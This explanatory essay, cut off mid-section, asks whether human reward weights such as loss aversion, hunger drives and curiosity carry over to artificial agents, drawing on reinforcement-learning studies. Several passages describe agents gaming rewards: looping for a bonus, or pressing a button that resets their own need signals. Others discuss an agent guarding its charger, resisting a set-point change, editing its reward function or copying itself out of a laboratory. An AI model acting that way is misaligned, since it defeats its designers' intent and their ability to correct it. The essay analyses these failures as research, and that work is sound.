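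To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples likely rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. In their simulations, the training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava. The cautious robot generally avoided it, because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. Caution still helped in a harder version, where the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no category for lava, but it helped less when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

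That study didn't measure human weights, but an engineer could treat a measured weight in the same way. A loss weight estimated from gambles of up to 20 yuan is evidence about small losses, but weak evidence about losing a house. Suppose the plausible weights for a large loss run from 1 to 4. An adviser with a fixed weight of 2 would accept an even chance of winning 300,000 or losing 100,000, because the average reward is +50,000. A cautious adviser would use the weight of 4 and refuse, because the average reward is then −50,000.

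This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would steer clear of an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also works only if the rewards the robot considers include one close to the true reward. And it assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, whereas errors in measuring human weights are often systematic, as when a researcher assumes the wrong discount factor.

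Planning for the worst case also needs a baseline, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. In the tests, the robot did best when it compared each route with its typical behaviour in training, so in effect it fell back on what it had done before. A machine with a different body may be unable to fall back on the behaviour of the people whose rewards were measured.

Caution is sometimes not enough to choose an action. After the wires are swapped, pressing left might be worth nothing if the person wanted food, and pressing right might be worth nothing if they liked the left button, so the two choices are equally bad in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers in such cases, and here one question would be enough.

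## What happens to rewards for bodily needs in an agent without that body?

People value food more when they are hungry. A researcher who measures the reward weight of food by how hard people work for it will therefore get a higher weight before lunch than after, even with the same people and the same food. The difference comes from their bodies, so it is unclear what either weight would mean in a machine that never gets hungry.

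Hunger is a **homeostatic drive**, a need that grows when unmet and fades when satisfied. Homeostatic reinforcement learning models this by making the reward depend on the agent's internal state as well as on what it receives.

### Reward as the fall in a drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of levels, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. Each has a set point that the body defends, and a need is the gap between the level and its set point. The drive combines all the needs into one number:

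D = (need₁ⁿ + need₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises as a need grows. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the need squared.

A meal that takes the need for food from 0.8 to 0.3 then brings a reward of 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. A meal four-fifths as large, which takes the need from 0.4 to 0, brings 0.16, less than a third as much. Eating the larger meal at a need of 0.4 would overshoot the set point by 0.1 and bring only 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

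The reward for a small bite is roughly the size of the bite times the slope of the drive, and the slope is twice the need. This slope is the closest thing in the theory to a reward weight on food. It is 1.6 at a need of 0.8, 0.8 at a need of 0.4, and zero at the set point.

The weight also depends on the person's other needs. With the same n and m, a meal that takes the need for food from 0.5 to 0 gives a reward of 0.25 if the person isn't thirsty, but about 0.03 if their need for water is 1. An ordinary weighted sum can't reproduce this, because each feature has the same weight whatever the values of the others.

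The curve also affects attitudes to risk. At a need of 0.8, a guaranteed meal of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.48, while an even chance of a meal of 0.8 or nothing gives 0.32 on average. The agent prefers the guaranteed meal even though its reward function contains no weight on risk. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their formula does not explain why people treat gains and losses differently, and that it covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, so it does not yet extend to companionship or novelty.

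Their main proof links reward to the stability of the body:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

If the discount factor γ is below 1, an agent that maximizes its total reward also keeps its needs as low as possible. If γ is 1, only the starting and final drives affect the total, so an agent that starved for a week and then ate would collect as much reward as one that ate every day.

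### What sets the scale in a machine

How hungry people are during an experiment depends on how fast their bodies use up food. Suppose a person's need grows by 0.05 an hour. After ten hours it is 0.5, and a full meal brings a reward of 0.25, the square of the need. A robot whose need for charge grows by 0.005 an hour reaches only 0.05 in that time, and a full recharge brings a reward of 0.0025. The robot runs down ten times more slowly, but its reward is a hundred times smaller. If each could earn a reward of 0.1 by continuing to work, the person would stop to eat but the robot would keep working. An agent that never ran down would satisfy its need once and then get no further reward from food.

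A robot's battery is the most obvious substitute for a stomach. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a robot with a drive called Survival, which rises when its charge departs from the desired level. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, likens a robot's mechanical integrity to the integrity of a human body. A designer could also give a robot a set point for its processor temperature. Other people manage the power and cooling for a program in a data centre, so its designer would probably have to invent a need.

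*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because they are fundamental to keeping the agent viable. That is a good reason for choosing one set point over another, since a robot stops when its battery is empty. But the paper's reward formula multiplies the fall in the drive by a constant, β, and the robot's survival does not determine β. The reward also depends on the unit of measurement. Recharging from half full to full earns a reward of 0.25 if the designer records the battery level as a fraction, and 2,500 if as a percentage.

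A designer could adjust the weight β until the robot reliably returned to its charger in time. The result would be sensible for that robot, but only the shape of the curve would come from biology. A weight measured in people might well be too high, since a person who does not eat will die, while a robot with a flat battery may only need someone to plug it in.

When an agent has several needs, the designer also has to decide how much each one counts. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto in which the weight on each drive changed over time with that drive's priority, so even a single agent had no constant weight to copy.

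Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested how much the speed of depletion matters for invented needs. Agents in a small simulated grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew by a fixed amount at every step, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and the agents received a reward equal to any fall in the drive, on top of the task reward for reaching the goal.

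Metoyer kept the weights the same and changed only how fast the needs grew. The table counts the runs in which agents ended up repeating a rewarded event over and over, such as dropping the key and picking it up again:

| Growth of each need per step | Runs in which agents repeated rewarded events |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

At a still faster growth rate, the repetition brought little reward. The agents kept their need to pick things up low, while their other two needs stayed close to the maximum. In a second maze, the habit appeared early in training and then almost always faded, so the effect of the growth rate also depends on the environment.

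A designer could avoid choosing a weight for energy by leaving it out of the reward. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes putting curious agents in an environment with limited resources, so that they could not sustain some of the repetitive habits they would otherwise fall into. Running out of energy would then matter because it would limit what the agent could do.

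### Would agents with limited appetites be safer?

Mineault and colleagues hoped that a homeostatic drive would restrain a paperclip maximiser. Pihlakas (2024) develops this argument in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, using test environments where an agent loses points for having too little or too much food or water. Pihlakas argues that such limits lower the stakes and reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

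In a longer essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Pihlakas adds that an agent told to make 100 paperclips would stop at about 100 and then do nothing. Squaring the needs before adding them up also stops the agent from pursuing one need and neglecting the others. A need of 0.8 for water and none for food gives a drive of 0.64, while a need of 0.4 for each gives only 0.32.

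Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent may have little total reward at stake. If it has a single need that runs from 0 to 1, its drive stays within that range, and its total discounted reward lies between the starting drive minus 1 and the starting drive. The best and worst possible totals therefore differ by at most 1, however long the agent runs. As with the shrinking paperclip reward, a fixed penalty of 2 for injuring someone would outweigh any reward from the need, as long as the agent was sure that the injury would happen.

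This protection depends on the rest of the reward function. Without a penalty for injuring people, the agent would injure someone to reduce its drive by 0.001. If the agent were also rewarded for money, that part of its reward would have no upper limit. Pihlakas acknowledges that many objectives, such as accumulating money, are open-ended, and suggests giving them diminishing rewards as well.

A satisfied agent may not rest, because its needs will come back. Pihlakas gives the example of novelty, which can satisfy a person for a day but not for good. An agent that values future rewards has a reason to prepare. Keramati and Gutkin count such foresight as a strength of their theory. Animals that receive a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, learn to warm up in advance, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same. A fully charged robot with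 similar foresight might guard its charger.

Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to accept correction because it has little left to gain once it is satisfied, and because its designers would build it to expect its set points to change. But under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, moving a satisfied agent's set point by 0.5 raises its drive from 0 to 0.25, which is a punishment. An agent that foresaw the change would have a reason to prevent it, unless its designers removed that reason. Pihlakas says the details of how to do so still need work.

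### Lowering the drive without meeting the need

An agent could also reduce its drive by interfering with the signal that measures the need. Animals can be misled in a similar way. Keramati and Gutkin propose that reward depends on what an animal senses when it eats or drinks, because digestion is too slow for the animal to learn from. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. It would also explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount to their stomachs.

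Very tasty food may add a bonus unrelated to need. When Keramati and Gutkin included such a bonus in their simulations, the agents ate past their set point. With a squared drive, a bonus of 0.1 on a meal of 0.5 has the same effect as raising the set point by 0.1.

A machine might be able to change its need signals directly. In the key-and-door experiment, Metoyer gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero without penalty. Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In one comparison, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while those with resettable needs solved it in 1 of 20.

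Solving the task was the best policy, but the trained agents failed to learn it. Metoyer proved that the rewards for needs could never total more than the starting drive of 0.75, with or without resets. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and still reached the goal could collect a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents collected only about 0.7.

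The agents' choices remained almost random, and they did not come to favor the reset either. When the needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less often than the 14 percent expected by chance. This is probably because the agents had been learning what to do from the rewards tied to their needs. Once a press had emptied the needs, picking up the key brought almost no reward, and the goal was too far away for most agents to learn from the task reward alone.

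Adding a penalty for each press of the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01, agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it in all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted that they would still fail at 0.1. A penalty this small was enough because an agent that solves the task relieves most of its needs along the way. In a simplified version of the grid, resetting improved the best policy's reward by only 0.01 to 0.05.

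### A reward chosen by search

Metoyer had designed those needs by hand, so better weights might have resisted the reset. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) let a computer choose them. The agent had four needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount by which the event relieved it, and a rate at which it grew back, making twelve numbers in all.

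An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 combinations. The programs trained agents with each combination on two tasks and scored it by the agents' average success rate over all of training. Metoyer retested the best candidates and kept one winner from each search. Metoyer had published the plan for the later tests before the search began.

The final test included a task that neither search had used, in which the agent had to find a key in one of several rooms and open a locked door:

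| Reward added to the task reward | Learning score on the unseen task | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Metoyer's earlier hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The evolutionary winner helped on an unseen task, but it was far less reliable than the hand-designed needs. The hand-designed needs had an advantage because Metoyer had set them to respond, for this task, only to picking up a key and opening the locked door. On one of the training tasks, where they responded to any object and any door, they scored 0.073 against the evolutionary winner's 0.349. Part of the gap on the unseen task may also come from the evolutionary winner's need to open doors, which did not return once satisfied. An agent could satisfy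 it at the first door and have no further incentive to open the locked one. Metoyer has not tested this explanation.

Performance on the training tasks revealed little about the two winners' weights. The evolutionary winner put a weight of 0.63 on picking things up and 0.97 on dropping them, while the random winner put 0.04 and −0.11 on the same events. Their scores were close on the training tasks and clearly different only on the unseen task.

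Metoyer then retrained agents on the key-and-door task using the reward that won the evolutionary search, with and without the free reset. The reset cut the learning score from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of runs that solved the task from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286 on the same task in a separate set of runs, so the reset seems to have made the evolved reward worse than no added reward.

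The selected weights help explain this collapse. Only the need for new views grew back, so pressing the reset once emptied the other three needs for the rest of the episode. After that, picking up the key or opening the door brought no added reward. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions has a 79 percent chance of pressing the reset within its first ten steps.

We can't tell from this how a drive measured in people would behave in a machine. The weights came from a search, and the needs were for events in a grid. Because three of the four needs never returned once met, the selected reward consisted mostly of one-off bonuses and had little in common with hunger. Metoyer used one learning algorithm throughout and tested the reset on the searched reward in only one task. People also have no button that switches off hunger without a penalty, so a human drive might survive in a machine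 that is penalized for resetting.

The results count against the idea that a ceiling makes a reward safe from exploitation. They also weaken the argument for borrowing human drives because natural selection has already tested them. Selection can remove only the failures that occur while it is operating, and Metoyer's searches never included a reset, just as human ancestors had no saccharin. Metoyer recommends adding any shortcuts a designer can foresee to the environments used for the search. Nobody can do the same for human evolution, so an engineer who installed a human drive would have to keep the need signal out of the agent's reach or penalize the agent for changing it.

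## Does the same reward produce the same goals in a different learner?

Metoyer's searches kept the drives that best trained one particular learning program. Natural selection may likewise have kept the human rewards that made up for the limits of human learning. If so, a human reward could mislead an agent with different limits, even in the same environment.

In a toy example, an agent starts with two choices. "Snack" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "step" gives no reward and leads to a midpoint. There, "finish" gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, while "back" gives no reward and returns the agent to the start. The designer wants the agent to choose "finish".

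An agent that looks only one action ahead compares 1 with 0 and takes the snack. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for "step", the agent takes the step, then compares 10 with 0 at the midpoint and finishes, so the bonus makes up for its short lookahead.

An agent that plans for its whole future with a discount factor of 0.99 never needed the bonus, because stepping and then finishing is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The bonus raises this to about 12. But the agent can now also go back from the midpoint and collect the bonus again on every second move, which is worth

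2 + 2 × 0.99² + 2 × 0.99⁴ + … = 2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 100

so it loops forever and never finishes.

An agent that looks only three actions ahead and replans after every move can fall into this trap. Suppose that at the midpoint, finishing at once is worth 10, while going back, returning to the midpoint and then finishing is worth 11.8. The agent goes back, but each time it returns to the midpoint it makes the same plan, so it never finishes.

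| Actions the agent looks ahead | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the snack | Finishes |
| 2 | Finishes | Finishes |
| 3 or more | Finishes | Loops forever |

Patience has a similar effect. With the bonus, an agent that plans for its whole future finishes if its discount factor is 0.90 and loops if it is 0.91.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate an agent's reward function from the standard by which its designer judges it. They call that standard fitness, because the designer they have in mind is evolution. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness on average:

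r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history when it learns from r, F is the fitness of that history, and the average is over all the environments the agent might be placed in. The history depends on how the agent learns, so a different learner can have a different r*. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem. Rewarding fitness directly is always one of the options, so the optimal reward never does worse than that.

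In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every function that beat the best function based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range around it helped. Agents with much larger penalties rarely went thirsty, but they ate little.

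An agent that knew from the start that thirst prevents eating would not need the penalty for thirst, since a reward for eating would be enough to make it drink. The penalty presumably helps because this agent has to discover the connection by trial and error. A researcher who measured the agent's reward weights would correctly find a dislike of thirst, but its size would be specific to this way of learning.

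In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues found something like a reward for play. Food came in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as it opened a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 on an ordinary step but only −0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward practised finding and opening boxes before there was anything to eat, so they were ready when the food arrived.

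Even the −0.05 reward per step was probably there partly to help the agents learn. Their value estimates began close to zero, so a small negative reward made the actions they had tried look worse than untried ones, which encouraged exploration. An agent that started with much lower estimates would not get this benefit. The agents in the original experiment could not quit, but an agent that could end the task at any time would have a reason to, because −0.05 per step adds up to −5 at a discount factor of 0.99.

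### Weights that depend on foresight and memory

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limits directly. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and each time the bird ate one, a new worm appeared elsewhere. Besides the reward for eating, the bird could receive a bonus for taking actions it had not recently taken in the same place.

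A bird that planned no steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. One that planned at least eight steps ahead could always find its way to the worm, so the bonus did not help it. For birds that planned fewer than eight steps but at least one, the bonus helped a lot, and in some cases was worth at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's.

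In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it reached it, and did not remember which corridors it had just searched. The table shows how often it ate:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Moving at random | 6 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 75 |
| Able to keep track of where the worm might be | 115 |

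The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. Anyone who inferred this bird's reward from its behaviour would correctly conclude that novelty counts almost seven times as much as food, even though the designer cared only about worms. In a bird with a good memory, the same weights would probably lead to a lot of pointless searching.

Human curiosity may work in the same way. Singh and colleagues review evidence that it is innate. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food, and hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. An agent that could calculate exactly how useful a piece of information would be could explore without being curious. If curiosity stands in for that calculation, its weight in people reflects what they can't calculate, and an AI that can calculate more might need less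 curiosity.

This is a conjecture about humans, and nobody knows which human rewards it applies to. A dislike of injury would be useful to almost any agent with a body. Singh and colleagues argue that rewards differ by degree in how directly they serve fitness, and the less direct ones seem more likely to depend on the learner. Also, evolution selected for reproduction, which is not what an engineer or the person measured is aiming for.

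An engineer could copy evolution's method instead of its results and search for the reward that best suits the new agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, try to improve the reward using the agent's own experience. Any such search, though, needs a standard for judging the results. That standard is easy to write down when the goal is to eat worms, but nobody can write one down for everything people care about, which is one of the main reasons for borrowing human rewards.

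### Rewards that carried over

Some rewards fitted to a limited agent still work after a change. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues added a dark room where the bird could not tell two locations apart. Its predictions there were wrong, so it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for places where the bird's predictions were unreliable, so the bird took the long way round.

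They then tried the same reward in a room with a giant fan, which the bird's model of the world also failed to predict. The bird ate 34 worms per 1,000 steps when rewarded only for eating, and 78 with the reward tuned in the dark room. A reward tuned to the fan gave 81, and the best possible behaviour gave 83. Even rounded weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for unreliable predictions and 0.05 for unfamiliar actions worked well in both rooms. However, both tests used the same bird with the same kind of blind spot.

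An experiment with a swinging two-part arm comes closer to changing the learner. The agent had to raise the arm's tip above a line, and the researchers varied how finely it could distinguish the arm's positions and speeds. Rewarding height sped up learning at every resolution except the coarsest, and the best reward was about the same at all of them, roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1.

That reward may have transferred because height is a good guide to progress at any resolution. But the line was at a height of 0.5. If a more skilful learner could hold the tip just below it, it would collect about 0.4 per step until it finished, so it would have the same reason to delay as the looping agent.

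### Training a new agent on a learned reward

A learned reward can work poorly for a new agent even when that agent uses the same algorithm as the old one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from preferences. A person compares pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward that explains the person's choices. The agent trains on that reward while producing more clips to compare. Researchers usually judge the reward by how well this agent performs at the end of training.

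McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and used it to train a new agent that initially behaved at random. They simulated the person's choices from a reward they already knew, so they could score both agents against that reward.

In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. More training made the first agent better but the new agent worse. They suggest this is because a well-trained agent produces clips of mostly good running, which give the reward network little information about how to score the stumbling that every new agent starts with.

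A second environment had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The first agents rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other room, and the networks sometimes assigned it a high reward by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but nearly as many did much worse, and some scored almost nothing. Averaging the rewards from five networks reduced these accidental high rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as its predecessor.

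The environments were simple, and in the two-room task extra training did not make the failures significantly worse. But the same gap could affect rewards inferred from human adults, who have already learned to avoid most terrible mistakes. Recordings of competent drivers contain almost no evidence about how bad it is to reverse down a motorway, and an agent learning from scratch may try it. This is less of a problem for a reward with only a few features, because a weight on the distance to the nearest car applies to both good and bad drivers.

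### Repairing a reward

If a reward misleads a new learner, designers may be able to correct the reward without starting again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a designer's flawed reward and add a correction learned from preferences. They train an agent on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. They then update the correction and repeat.

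Many corrections could explain the same preferences, so the method is biased toward small, targeted ones. If the designer's reward already ranks two pieces of behaviour correctly, the method is designed to leave it unchanged. If the ranking is wrong, the method is biased toward lowering the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it for the better one.

In the snack task, a person would prefer an agent that steps and finishes to one that loops. The preferred behaviour includes "step", so the correction would mainly lower the reward for "back". A penalty of 2 for going back is enough, because going back, stepping and then finishing is worth 9.8 at the midpoint, less than the 10 for finishing at once. The bonus still works for the one-step planner, so the repaired reward suits both agents.

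Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block other cars from entering a motorway. In another, a reward that overweighted the cost of diabetes treatment led the agent to sacrifice the patient's health. With the number of comparisons they allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried. As in McKinney and colleagues' study, a program simulated the human preferences.

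They also trained new agents from scratch on the repaired rewards. In all three tasks they report (traffic, diabetes and pandemic lockdown), the new agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the diabetes task.

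They advise training a new agent for about as long as the agents used to repair the reward. This makes sense because the comparisons can reveal only the mistakes those agents made, and longer training may produce others. But it limits how far a repaired reward can be trusted with a more capable learner. An engineer who borrows a human reward faces the same limit, and would have to watch how each new kind of agent behaves under that reward before correcting the reward.

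### Fitting a learner to people and moving it to new tasks

The way humans learn may itself be worth copying. In *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) fitted several learning models to the choices of 82 people. In each round, participants made two choices in a row, and chance partly decided where each one led. The experimenters changed the participants' goal, the amount of chance and the number of options during the task.

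One of the models is based on findings about the brain's prefrontal cortex. One part of it repeats actions that were rewarded before, and another plans ahead using what it has learned about where each action leads. The model gives more control to whichever part's predictions have been more reliable. The other models are an earlier version of this one, two deep Q-learners (a standard type of neural-network agent) and two meta-learners (networks trained to adapt quickly).

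The researchers then ran each fitted model on ten tasks, which had different layouts and different patterns of change in the role of chance. They counted a model as successful if it did reliably better than random choice, which is a low bar:

| Model | Fitted to people's choices? | Tasks it succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired model | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| Earlier brain-inspired model | Yes | 6 of 10 |
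| Meta-learner | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| Meta-learner | No, trained only on the task's reward | 6 of 10 |
| Deep Q-learner | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Deep Q-learner | No, trained only on the task's reward | 0 of 10 |

The meta-learner fitted to people matched their choices best, but it succeeded on only four tasks. In simulations of the original task, only the newer brain-inspired model responded to changes in the goal and the amount of randomness much as people did. So a close match to people's choices was a poor guide to whether a model had captured how they learned.

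This is encouraging for brain-inspired design, but it is weak evidence that values fitted to people transfer to artificial agents. The researchers had no brain-inspired model that wasn't fitted to people to compare against, so the model's success may come from its structure rather than the fitted values. The meta-learner had fewer successes when it was fitted to people. All ten tasks were variations on the same two-step design, and each person supplied only about 400 rounds of data, which is very little for a deep network.

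The fitted numbers controlled how the model learned and when it switched between repeating and planning. They were also not reward weights, since the tasks supplied the reward. Eckstein and colleagues found that learning rates change greatly from task to task, which suggests that even these fitted numbers may not be a stable property of a person.

### How much should a brain signal count?

Suzie Kim and colleagues at Korea University put the brain's electrical response to mistakes directly into a robot's reward. A program estimates from scalp recordings the probability p that the person saw a mistake, and the robot's reward on each step is

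reward = task reward + w × signal

where the signal is higher when a mistake is less likely. The researchers have to choose w themselves, because the brain signal does not come with a weight.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts with implicit human feedback, compared with none when it had only the task reward and 54 percent when it had a detailed hand-written reward.

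The group tested the weight in two studies. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the best results. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried five values and got the best results at 0.3:

| Weight on the brain signal | Successful attempts |
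|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Both studies used recordings from the same twelve people, so differences between people can't explain the gap. But they turned the probability of a mistake, p, into a signal differently. Kim's thesis used 1 − p, which gives a little reward even for an almost certain mistake, while the other study used 0.5 − p, which is negative for likely mistakes. With a weight of 0.7, the thesis's version adds 0.35 more reward at every step. Each attempt in the thesis lasted 1,000 steps, so every policy got the same extra total and the best policy did not change. A constant like this can still affect how a program learns, as it did for the agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

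Training length also differed, at 150,000 steps in the thesis and 250,000 in the other study. A signal that helps early in training may interfere once the arm can already do the task. But noise could explain much of the difference, because success rates varied so much between runs that the standard deviations were larger than the averages. The best weight in the thesis's set-up might also be above 0.7, the highest value it tried.

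The twelve people had also been watching a different robot, and the program replayed their recordings while the simulated arm trained, so nobody was reacting to this arm's mistakes. If people watched the arm as it learned, the best weight might be different again.

### A reward function is not a goal

So far, the looping agent has pursued exactly what its reward favours, but a trained agent's goals can also differ from its reward function. Byrnes explains why in *Reward Function Design*. A planning agent can't receive a reward for something it hasn't done yet, so it judges each plan with its value function, the learned estimate of future reward. Learning makes this estimate more accurate in familiar situations, but the estimate can still be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

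Suppose a far-sighted agent learns the snack task by trial and error, receives the bonus for "step", and has never tried "back". It expects 10 from finishing and nothing from going back, so it finishes every time. If it tries "back" even once, it can learn that this leads to the start, which is now worth about 12, and it may soon begin to loop. The reward function and the learning rule are the same in both cases, but the agent's goal depends on which actions it has tried.

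Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug that many people refuse to try because they don't want to become addicted. In his account, the reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the value function scores it as bad and determines their choice. Some people go further and change their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, for example, which makes drinking unpleasant.

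This makes sense from the person's point of view. For an engineer who wrote the reward function, though, it would mean that the agent was avoiding what the function rewarded and perhaps editing the function to match its own aims. Normally the agent would learn from experience and the estimate would improve, but Byrnes points out that this comes too late if the agent plans to alter the reward function or copy itself out of the laboratory.

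The example is not clear-cut, because people may refuse the drug after accurately forecasting that it would lower their total reward. If the drug gives a reward of 10 once and −1 on every later step, its total at a discount factor of 0.99 is 10 − 99 = −89, so an agent that perfectly maximised its reward would refuse it. The example separates goals from rewards only if people would also refuse a drug that brought more reward overall, such as one that was safe and free for life. Many people probably would, much as they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine.

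What an engineer should copy depends on how far a person's values differ from what their reward system responds to. One view is that the reward system alone does not contain those values. It would respond strongly to heroin even if the person does not want heroin, because that preference comes from what they have learned. On this view, the same rewards with different experiences would produce different values, so an engineer would need to reproduce much of the experience as well.

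The opposing view is that rewards trained the learned system, so they still determine its goals except where it has generalised wrongly. The value estimates would then be a useful place to check and adjust an AI's goals. Butlin is closer to this view, since he treats people's innate responses as their most fundamental values. The disagreement is partly about how often such errors occur, and they should be most common in an agent that makes plans nobody has made before.

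Byrnes does not think more accurate learning would solve the problem. An agent whose goals fit the reward function too closely will exploit every error in it, like the agent that loops for the bonus. An engineer could stop the learning early, which would work in the snack task if the agent had learned to finish but had not yet tried "back". But Byrnes considers a simple cut-off too crude, and an agent that stops updating its goals keeps whatever it has learned by then, including its mistakes. He has no solution to this trade-off.

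## What happened when human loss aversion was used to train language models?

Developers usually finish training a language model on answers that someone has judged good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method based on prospect theory that treats good answers as gains and bad answers as losses. The method weights gains and losses separately, so the researchers could test a human-like loss weight. Counting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones made the model much worse at reasoning than counting them equally, though the general shape of the human value function helped.

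### The human value function

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, which is often what they already have:

- v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain
- v(z) = −λ·(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

Here z is the outcome, z₀ is the reference point and λ is the loss weight. The exponent α sets the curvature. If α is below 1, each extra unit matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point.

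In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published median estimates of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. They had offered people gambles for money and asked what sure sum seemed as good as each gamble (its certainty equivalent).

With these numbers, a gain of 150 is worth 150^0.88 ≈ 82 and a loss of 100 is worth −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129, so the person refuses an even chance of either. The gain would have to be about 251 before they accepted. (This leaves out the theory's separate rule for how people perceive probabilities.)

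Later estimates of the loss weight are lower than 2.25. Brown and colleagues estimated a 95 percent probability that the mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites two other analyses. One covered 17 studies and found a loss weight of 1.31. The other re-examined Brown and colleagues' data and found a weight of 1.07 for gambles in which gains and losses were of equal size and came in no particular order.

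The curvature varies too. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 24 percent of the estimates for losses had an α of 1 or more, which means the curve is straight or bends the opposite way from Tversky and Kahneman's.

### How KTO works

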